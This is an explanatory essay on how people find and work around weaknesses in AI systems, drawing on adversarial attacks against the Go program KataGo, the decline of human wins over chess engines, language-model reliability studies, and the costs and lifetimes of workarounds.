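Avoiding a weakness leaves no failure in the records, but each successful exploit adds one, which gives other people a reason to act. The OGS moderator told the program's owner about the early passes and got no reply for several days. When a second person started using the trick, the moderator shut down all the related programs. The fix was fairly easy, and the programs were back within a few days.

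KataGo's trouble with rings followed a similar course over a longer time. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled that the weakness was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021. But according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo didn't begin training on hand-written ring positions until December 2022, soon after Wang and colleagues published their cyclic attack. The timing suggests that fixing a rare misjudgment became more urgent once people could use it to win.

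*Potential rank inflation on OGS* reports that Wu put these positions into about 0.08% of KataGo's training games. KataGo normally plays its training games from the beginning. Wu had already used this method for other blind spots, mostly with positions from professional games in which a person had found a better move than KataGo.

He also published a set of test positions so that anyone could check how a program handled rings. They showed that partway through the new training, KataGo began making the opposite error and became too pessimistic about some rings that were safe. This would have been hard to detect from wins and losses alone. Later attackers still beat the retrained program.

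Exploits also give an incomplete picture of a weakness. Endangered rings are rare in normal games, so the cyclic attack's high win rate is a poor measure of how often the flaw affects someone who uses KataGo to review her own games. One OGS user had used the same version for that purpose since February 2020 and had never seen such a position.

People also look hardest for weaknesses they can benefit from, and those who benefit may keep them secret. Wang and colleagues published their attack because they were doing research, but the cheat on OGS had good reason to hide his.

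### What evaluators can do

A simple first step is to log the tasks that people hold back or abandon. In the example with 100 tasks, the model failed on five of the 82 it received. If the company also knows that staff held back 18, it can work out that the model would have failed on between five and 23 of the full 100. The range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 14 and shows that the recorded failure rate of 6% may be much too low.

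Logging takes little time, but it means more monitoring of staff, and people may forget to log tasks they never considered giving to the model. The developers in METR's study described their tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so METR could see which ones they left unfinished. It had to rely on a survey to learn about the tasks they never submitted.

To narrow the range, the company needs to test the model on tasks that its staff didn't select. It could draw tasks at random from everything people do, run the model on them in the background and compare its answers with the work people produced. With 100 tasks, an estimate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points, but checking the answers would take 67 hours at ten minutes each. The company would also have to repeat the test when the model changed.

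METR listed several ways to repair its experiment. It could give developers fixed tasks so that they couldn't choose their own, but those tasks might not resemble their usual work. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, though going back to $150 an hour would triple the cost of each hour. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the bias from which tasks developers choose, but METR expects it would increase the bias from which developers take part, and it would detect differences in productivity less reliably. Questionnaires don't require anyone to work without AI, but developers' estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong.

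Courts and hospitals often can't collect the missing outcomes, so they need statistical methods. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating AI systems under selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated them on a criminal justice case. If a kind of case never appears in the data, any precise estimate for it must rely on an assumption.

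Organisations can also ask people to record their workarounds. A developer can learn where to look from a note such as "summarised by hand because the log was too long", but not from a count of missing tasks. Writing the note takes a minute, but someone then has to read it and act on it. Otherwise people may stop reporting problems, as a nurse quoted by Tucker and Edmondson said of her colleagues' suggestions: "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

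Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift with staff, make it safe to raise problems and follow up on what they hear. This costs money, but they estimate that workarounds wasted $256,000 of nursing time a year in a 200-bed hospital. They expect that fixing the causes would pay for itself, though they did not test this.

Without waiting for her employer, the office worker could occasionally give the model a full log and check the answer. On the earlier figures, each successful trial saves her ten minutes compared with summarising, and each failure adds 20 minutes.

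Summarising takes the least work overall only if the model fails on more than a third of full logs. A model that failed that often would have less than a 4% chance of getting eight in a row right, so after eight successes she would have good reason to stop summarising, provided her checks catch the model's mistakes.

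## Stronger systems: which weaknesses disappear, which move and which remain

If the office worker's model handles eight full logs in a row, the weakness she works around is probably gone. How soon that happens depends partly on how the developer improves the model. A game program can search more before each move or train for longer by the same method. A developer can also make a targeted repair, by finding one weakness and training against it, or switch to a new design, such as a different kind of neural network. New releases often combine these changes, but evidence from games helps to separate their effects.

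### The end of human wins in chess

Chess histories usually date the last human win over a top engine under tournament conditions to 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, who had won a world title in 2002, beat Fritz in a team match in Bilbao. ChessBase's *Bilbao* (2005) includes a report by the arbiter, David Levy, who had beaten Cray Blitz in 1984 by playing patient, noncommittal moves.

Fritz gave up a pawn early for faster development, in a type of position where faster development doesn't make up for the lost pawn. Ponomariov was close to winning when he pushed a pawn two squares to attack Fritz's queen. He had forgotten that Fritz could capture it *en passant*, a rule that lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares to land beside it. His position collapsed and he wanted to resign. Then Fritz played a losing bishop move that appeared to win because the refutation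 was further ahead than it could search.

The horizon effect decided the game by saving Ponomariov from his own blunder, but he hadn't set out to exploit it. The next round was a better test of anti-computer play. Two of the three grandmasters quickly got a blocked centre, which programs usually handled poorly, but the machines still won the round 2½–½, according to ChessBase's *Wham! 2½-½ for the machines in Bilbao*. They won the match 8–4. *Learn to Play Chess* records Ponomariov's as the only human win in the 12 games.

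The 2005 date leaves out casual games such as Nakamura's three-minute win over Rybka in 2008. It also partly reflects when grandmasters stopped playing engines on equal terms. ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) describes Bilbao as one of the last top events of its kind.

### How the old gaps in chess closed

Chess programs pushed the horizon further away by searching more moves ahead. A chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking one half-move further multiplies the work by 35 if the program checks everything. With a standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move too bad to choose. At best this cuts the multiplier to about six. Later engines cut it further by spending little time on moves that look unpromising, and computers also got faster.

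A plan whose benefit appears after sixteen half-moves works against a chess program that searches ten half-moves ahead, but not against one that searches twenty. To beat the stronger program, the player needs a slower plan, which is harder to find and gives the program more chances to disrupt it by accident. The weakness remains, but deeper search has made it too difficult for people to exploit.

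Learned evaluation dealt with a different problem, which was that programmers used to set the value of a pawn or the penalty for an exposed king by hand. A player could offer a pawn knowing that the program would overvalue it. A neural network adjusts these values over millions of positions, so if taking such pawns tends to lead to worse results, its estimates for those positions fall. Leela Chess Zero learned this way from self-play. Stockfish, a leading engine that searches very deeply, added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020. An engine with a good evaluation can detect a slow plan from its early signs, without searching as far as the payoff.

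Fortresses are harder to fix. An engine with a large material lead nearly always wins, so its training contains few positions in which the lead is useless, and more search often doesn't help. Engines still misjudge some fortresses, but this rarely helps opponents, because a fortress usually gives them only a draw and they have to reach it against an engine that plays better than they do in other positions. The weakness matters more to someone analysing a game, who may trust the engine's winning score in a drawn position. Playing the position out to check, as Friedel suggested, takes a few minutes.

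Strong play can fall short of perfect play even in much simpler games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested self-play training on Connect Four, for which researchers know the right result of every position. The program played well but could not find the best moves throughout a game. With correct moves added to its training, it made its first mistake later but still did not play perfectly. Adding correct moves did produce perfect games on one board size of Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid.

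More search also keeps finding errors in Go on a 9-by-9 board, which has less than a quarter of the normal area. The KataGo project publishes books of analysed openings for that size. An update in February 2026 made them about 70% larger and fixed various blind spots. It changed the verdict on some lines from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse.

### Repairing a Go program against known attacks

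Attempts to fix KataGo's trouble with rings give the clearest evidence on targeted repair. Tseng and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) tested three defences. They trained a new attacker against each defended version of the program, because a repair that stops only the old attack may just have moved the weakness.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which began in December 2022. After a year of this training, the original attacker no longer won any games. But a retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

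In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker and from the one that used the gift trick. By May the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which aimed for a bigger, longer ring. They started from an older attacker, and after only 293 more GPU-days of training the new one won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits.

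The second defence automated this cycle for nine rounds. The defender trained until it could beat the current attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. In each defence round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. Every defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games with moderate search.

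The ninth defender still lost to attackers trained after it. The table shows how often these attackers won, each using 600 visits per move.

| Program under attack | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | n/a | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | n/a | 75% | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Attacker from round nine | n/a | 59% | 42% |
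| Program after nine rounds | Trained separately | 81% | 4% | n/a |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic | n/a | n/a | 78% |

More search helped every time, but even with sixteen times as much, the strongest attackers still won between a quarter and more than half of their games. Tseng and colleagues found that the defended programs needed more extra search to beat these attackers than a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

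At 4,096 visits, one of the two attackers on the nine-round program won 4% of its games and the other won 59%. Someone who had trained only the first would have wrongly concluded that the program was nearly safe with that much search. Training progress was also hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so an attacker that seems stuck may just need more training.

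All nine attackers still targeted a ring, but they varied its size, its position and especially the shape of the small group inside it. A person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against them all by capturing the inner group in time, but the program seems to have learned each version more or less separately.

Defending against known attacks takes much less compute than finding new ones. Across the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully secure, but someone would have to find a way to produce them with less compute.

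The repairs also weakened the program. The nine-round version was rated 107 points below the original at 4,096 visits, and the original won 66% of the games in a direct match. The repaired program was still far stronger than any person, but KataGo's developer has to weigh that loss against protection from an attack that most users will never face. Most people use KataGo to analyse ordinary games, and the repaired program would give them slightly worse advice.

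A repair can make months of practice at beating the program useless without making the program secure. Pelrine beat repaired versions with modified attacks, one of which took him more than 20 attempts.

### Changing the design

Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, the third defence, did not help much, as the table shows. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. That share is small, but the attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

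Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of the transformer program saved at different stages of its self-play training. As the program became stronger at Go, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker. A smaller convolutional program trained for comparison showed the same pattern but became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so the transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional program of equal strength.

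The way human beginners play suggests one possible reason. Some rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but would also remove the inner group that a cyclic attack needs. Tseng and colleagues point out that these players lose this protection once they learn to leave dead stones alone. A program could change in the same way as it improves, though they did not test this.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers so that it can process both local fights and the whole board. In one test, based on 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack's success rate was 24% against this mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network was also stronger in normal play, winning 61% of games against a set of KataGo networks,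 compared with 54% for the convolutional one.

But Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against the old attack. KataGo's first repair had cut that attack's success rate to zero, and a retrained attacker soon got round the repair. The mixed network's 24% therefore suggests progress on rings, but it doesn't measure how often a determined opponent would beat the network.

### KataGo since 2024

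KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. It gives no results on rings, and nobody seems to have published a test that trained a new attacker against this network. Tseng and colleagues' results are a reason to run such a test, although their transformer was much smaller.

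Shin Jin-seo, the world's best player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 without a cyclic attack, though he received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts the handicap at about 17 points. After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin chose an opening with a long, largely settled sequence of moves, which left KataGo less of the board on which to catch up. He won the second game by 4½ points, so KataGo recovered most of the handicap.

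Shin was protecting a lead rather than exploiting a blind spot in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues list this opening, the Flying Dagger, among the tricky sequences on which KataGo gets extra training. The report adds that top players do best to avoid fights against AI, because an AI that starts a fight has almost certainly worked out what comes next. The match conditions also helped Shin, since KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, while he had five hours, then 30 seconds per move.

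### Whether language models fail where people expect

Users of language models need to know how often a model fails and whether they can predict when it will. Better models could fail less often without their failures becoming easier to predict.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested three families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even with the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, no questions were so easy that users could stop checking the answers. Earlier models had often avoided answering. Later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

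Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same problem from the user's side in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's answer to one question after seeing it answer another. For instance, if a model solves a hard physics problem, people may reasonably expect it to manage simple arithmetic. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their success on some questions made people overconfident about others.

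Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times, so the reported error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the problem they describe can persist as models improve. A user who trusts a model on the wrong tasks can lose more with a better one if its successes lead her to stop checking.

In the 2026 diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids hardly depended on whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams, but people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after the easy failures. The effect on bids may have been concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

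Anthis and colleagues suggest separating two properties of an error boundary: whether it matches what people expected, and how clearly they can see it. Unlike a person, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but nobody is confused about when to use one. On this view, an odd weakness need not cause much trouble if it is easy to learn. Their experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so it can't show whether they are right.

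Rare errors are harder to learn from, even when they follow a pattern. Suppose a model fails on one in five of the office worker's full logs. She needs to try 14 logs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in fifty, she needs to try about 150. In either case, she can expect to repair about three failures. But at one log a week, this takes 14 weeks with the first model and nearly three years with the second, by which time the developer will have changed the model.

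In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the tests mostly cover software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Workarounds that exist only because a task is too long for the model may therefore soon be unnecessary.

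However, a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. By the earlier figures, the office worker should summarise her logs whenever the model fails on more than a third of them, so she would keep her workaround for some time after the model reached METR's threshold. The measure also doesn't show which half of the tasks will fail.

### When habits outlast the model

A better model also changes what users should do, and those who keep their old habits miss part of the gain. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*. They gave 1,893 people ten attempts each to reproduce a target image by describing it to an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

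People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using the older model. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts people had written for the older model through DALL-E 3. About half of the improvement appeared even with these prompts, so it came from the better model. The other half came from people writing longer prompts with more descriptive words, presumably because the extra detail now made a difference.

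Someone who had learned to keep prompts short for DALL-E 2 and kept doing so with a stronger model would have got only about half of the benefit. The participants adapted within ten attempts, so catching up took little effort here. But they could immediately compare each image with the target, which is much easier than noticing that a report could have been better.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with a feature that automatically rewrote their prompts. They still did better than people with DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's benefit. The feature was meant to save users the work of writing detailed prompts. In a task that required a precise match, it interfered with details they had chosen.

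*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a second 2019 paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team of person and AI perform worse, rather than just waste part of the improvement. The assembly-line game with Marvin, in which accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, shows how this can happen.

Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and the old Marvin gets all of those wrong and the rest right. A worker who has learned this presses the button for small circles and accepts the other 80 answers, earning $3.20. An update then fixes the errors on circles but makes Marvin fail on 10 small squares.

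| Marvin's version and the worker's behaviour | Marvin's accuracy | Worker's earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, worker knows its weakness | 80% | $3.20 |
| New version, worker keeps the old habit | 90% | $1.20 |
| New version, worker has learned the new weakness | 90% | $3.60 |

The worker loses $2 per 100 objects until she notices, although Marvin now makes half as many mistakes. If the update had fixed 10 of the circles and left the other 10 alone, Marvin's accuracy would also have been 90%, but she would still have earned $3.20 with her old habit.

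Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here the new version is right on 70 of those 80 objects, a score of 87.5%. On three real prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing new errors more heavily during training when the old version got the case right. This usually makes the new version slightly less accurate, but its errors are more likely to be ones that users already know how to handle.

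That trade suits a hospital where hundreds of staff have learned one system's weaknesses. It makes less sense when most users are new, or when the old version was so poor that people had learned not to rely on it at all. A developer could also tell users which kinds of case have got worse. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, but it works only if the developer has tested for new errors and users read the notice.

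### How long a workaround has to last

Suppose a team spends 40 hours building a workaround that saves 2 hours a week. It breaks even after 20 weeks. If a new model removes the weakness after 15 weeks, the workaround has saved only 30 hours, 10 fewer than it took to build.

A cruder version might take 5 hours to build and save 1 hour a week:

| Weeks until the weakness disappears | Gain from the 40-hour workaround | Gain from the 5-hour workaround |
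|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 hours | +5 hours |
| 15 | −10 hours | +10 hours |
| 20 | 0 | +15 hours |
| 35 | +30 hours | +30 hours |
| 52 | +64 hours | +47 hours |

The cruder workaround is the better choice unless the weakness lasts more than 35 weeks.

Nobody knows in advance when a weakness will disappear, so a workaround that saves time on average may still lose time. Suppose the weakness has the same chance of disappearing in each week that it remains, and an even chance of being gone within 15 weeks. Its average lifetime is then about 22 weeks, because some weaknesses last much longer. The 40-hour workaround saves a net total of about 3 hours on average, but it has a 60% chance of losing time.

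METR's trend suggests roughly how long workarounds for task length will stay useful. If a team's tasks are twice as long as those models can complete with 50% success, models should reach that success rate on the team's tasks in about 16 weeks, too soon for the 40-hour workaround to save as much time as it took. If the team needs a much higher success rate, the workaround will stay useful for longer.

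Weaknesses that come from gaps in training can last for years, because general progress doesn't necessarily fill them. People first noticed the Go program KataGo's problem with rings of stones in about 2020 or 2021, and an attacker could still exploit it in the version from May 2024, after 17 months of targeted repair. It helps a team to know why a model fails before deciding how much to spend on working around the failure. Trouble with logs that are too long for the model will probably be fixed sooner than a tendency to misread a rare kind of entry with complete confidence.

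The team also needs to notice when the weakness has gone. If the old workaround then takes an hour a week longer than using the model directly, keeping it for ten more weeks wastes 10 hours. A short test after each new release would show whether the workaround is still needed.

Sharing a workaround is a more reliable way to quickly recover the time spent on it than guessing when the next model will be released. If five people each save 2 hours a week with the same script, together they recover the 40 hours of work in four weeks.
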